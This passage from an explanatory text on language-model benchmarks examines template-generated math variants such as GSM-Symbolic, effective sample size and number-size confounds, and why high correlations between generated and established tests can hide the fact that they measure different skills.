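The original values of 20, 2 and 60 give 5 hours. A program can choose new values and calculate the new answer, but it needs conditions such as $a > 4b$. Without this condition, it might choose $a = 8$ and $b = 2$, and Jay's snowballs would melt as fast as he made them.

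*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and generated 50 variants of each. A program checked that the original values met the template's conditions and produced the original answer. People then reviewed ten variants per template and rechecked any question that fewer than two models had solved. All 25 models did worse on the variants, though the drop was negligible for some, including GPT-4o. The researchers suspected contamination and also argued that language models don't truly reason.

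Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, re-examined 20 of the models and found that this argument went too far. One problem is that 50 variants of the same problem aren't 50 independent pieces of evidence. If $N$ questions come in groups of $m$ and results within a group have a correlation of $c$, they carry about as much information as

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (m-1)c}$$

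independent questions. With $N = 5{,}000$, $m = 50$ and $c = 0.5$, that is only 196. After allowing for the grouping, Długosz and colleagues found a statistically significant change for 8 of the 20 models. That is still far more than the one in 20 expected by chance, so the variants probably were harder for some models.

The other problem comes from the generator. Mirzadeh and colleagues had tried to keep the numbers in the original range, but the variants contained larger ones on average. To measure this, the re-analysis adds up the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers in each question:

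$$\gamma = \sum_{n} \log_{10} n$$

Jay's original problem has a $\gamma$ of about 4.6, and multiplying any one of its numbers by ten raises $\gamma$ by 1. Once the analysis accounted for $\gamma$, the change was no longer significant for four of the eight models. Those models may have struggled with arithmetic rather than with unfamiliar problems. The re-analysis covers only open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, all now old, but the fault in the number ranges would affect a comparison for any model.

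Templates therefore solve one problem of reuse but introduce some of the problems of simulators. A memorised answer no longer helps, and builders can produce new questions whenever they need them. But a missing condition or a wrong formula can spoil every variant, and an ambiguity in the source is copied into all 50 variants. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) tested three ways of solving GSM-Symbolic problems and found that all three failed on some of them. It notes that these problems might be ambiguous and suggests testing this by giving them to people.

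A test with new numbers can also be compromised if a model has trained on its template. Mirzadeh and colleagues published their templates, and *Learning Stratified Policies for Inference-Time Objectives* (2026) uses them as a task in research on how to train models. A model trained on these templates would learn a solution method that works for any numbers, so safer variants would need private templates, or at least problems with a different structure.

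Later projects vary other parts of the problem. *LPDS* (2026) uses the GSM-Symbolic templates to make problems harder without changing their logic, but getting enough variety required extending the lists of names and objects by hand. *GSM-SEM* (2026) rewrites the story and keeps the final answer fixed. This avoids recalculating the answer key but keeps the usual risks of rewording, which are that models may have memorised the answer and that the answer may no longer match the reworded problem.

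Many problems don't fit a template. *Putnam-AXIOM* (2025) has variants for 100 of its 522 university competition problems, and it excludes any problem without a single numerical or algebraic answer. The paper reports a sharp drop in accuracy on the variants. This drop is evidence about problems whose constants can change without altering the solution, and it may not hold for proofs.

### What a correlation of 0.969 can hide

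The highest agreement between a generated and an existing test comes from BenchMaker, which uses a language model to write multiple-choice questions from only a description of what to test. *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory* (Yuan, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.969 between 21 models' scores on BenchMaker's questions and on MMLU-Pro. This is a Pearson correlation, not a rank correlation. It measures how closely the two sets of scores follow a straight line, so it can be high even if one test is much easier than the other. The high correlation and a cost of about half a cent per question make it tempting to replace paid human test writers with BenchMaker.

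But two tests can agree this closely without measuring the same specific skill. Suppose a model's score on each test is its general ability plus a skill that only that test measures, and the two skills are unrelated. If general ability has a standard deviation of $\sigma_g$ across the models and each skill has one of $\sigma_s$, the correlation between the tests is

$$r = \frac{\sigma_g^2}{\sigma_g^2 + \sigma_s^2}$$

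With $\sigma_g = 20$ points and $\sigma_s = 3.6$, this gives a correlation of 0.969. A group that includes both small old models and large new ones could easily have such a spread. Among models of similar ability, with $\sigma_g = 4$, the same two tests would correlate at only 0.55. Rank correlations have the same weakness, because a much stronger model usually ranks higher on both tests.

Real benchmarks behave much like this. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) finds a positive rank correlation between every pair of benchmarks it studies, with an average of 0.79, and scores on all of them rise with a model's release date. *Benchmark^2* (2026) reports a Kendall correlation of 0.80 between IFEval, which tests whether models follow precise instructions, and EQ-Bench, which tests emotional understanding. Leaving ties aside, the two tests therefore put 90% of model pairs in the same order.

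Generated and original tests are less likely to agree within individual subjects than on average. *YourBench* (2025) introduces a generator that writes questions from source documents, and uses it to imitate seven MMLU subjects. When scores were averaged over the subjects, eight models ranked in the same order on the original and generated questions, with a Pearson correlation of 0.96. Over the 56 combinations of model and subject, the correlation was 0.38. Part of that drop may be harmless, since some subjects could have become harder than others for every model. But someone choosing a model for one subject needs the two tests to agree within that subject, and the averaged correlation of 0.96 is little evidence that they do.

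Researchers can also remove general ability from the comparison, but doing so can itself make correlations negative. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) subtracts the main component that five benchmarks share, after which seven of the ten correlations become negative, with an average of −0.24. Subtracting a common component from five equally related tests would by itself produce an average of −0.25. The positive correlation of 0.53 that remains between GSM8K and HumanEval, a programming test, is more informative.

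It is better to estimate general ability from separate tests. *A Statistical Audit of Physical AI Benchmark Redundancy* (2026) estimates it from nine general benchmarks and attributes to it roughly half of the agreement between 12 benchmarks about the physical world. After accounting for general ability, some pairs still agreed, which suggests that they share a more specific skill, while the agreement between others collapsed. BenchMaker's questions and MMLU-Pro could be compared in the same way.

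The most direct evidence would come from varying the skill and the method of construction separately. For example, a team could write one test of negation and one of arithmetic by hand, then generate another of each. If the two negation tests agree more with each other than the two generated tests do, the skill matters more than who wrote the questions. Psychologists have used this kind of design since 1959. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, adapted it to 56 existing benchmarks and 53 models. Tests of different capabilities often agreed as strongly as tests of the same one, and in some cases a shared format mattered more than a shared subject. One measure from BBQ, a test of social bias, agreed more with reasoning tests than with other tests of bias.

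Desai and colleagues also compare tests item by item. They hide a fifth of the models' answers and predict them twice, once with a single ability score per model for both tests and once with a separate score for each test. If separate scores predict the hidden answers better, the tests probably measure different things. This method uses far more information than one total per model, but it assumes that each test measures a single ability.

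All of these comparisons need many models. In *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), the rank correlation between two safety measures was −0.64 across seven models, which looked like a trade-off, but 0.02 across 18 models.
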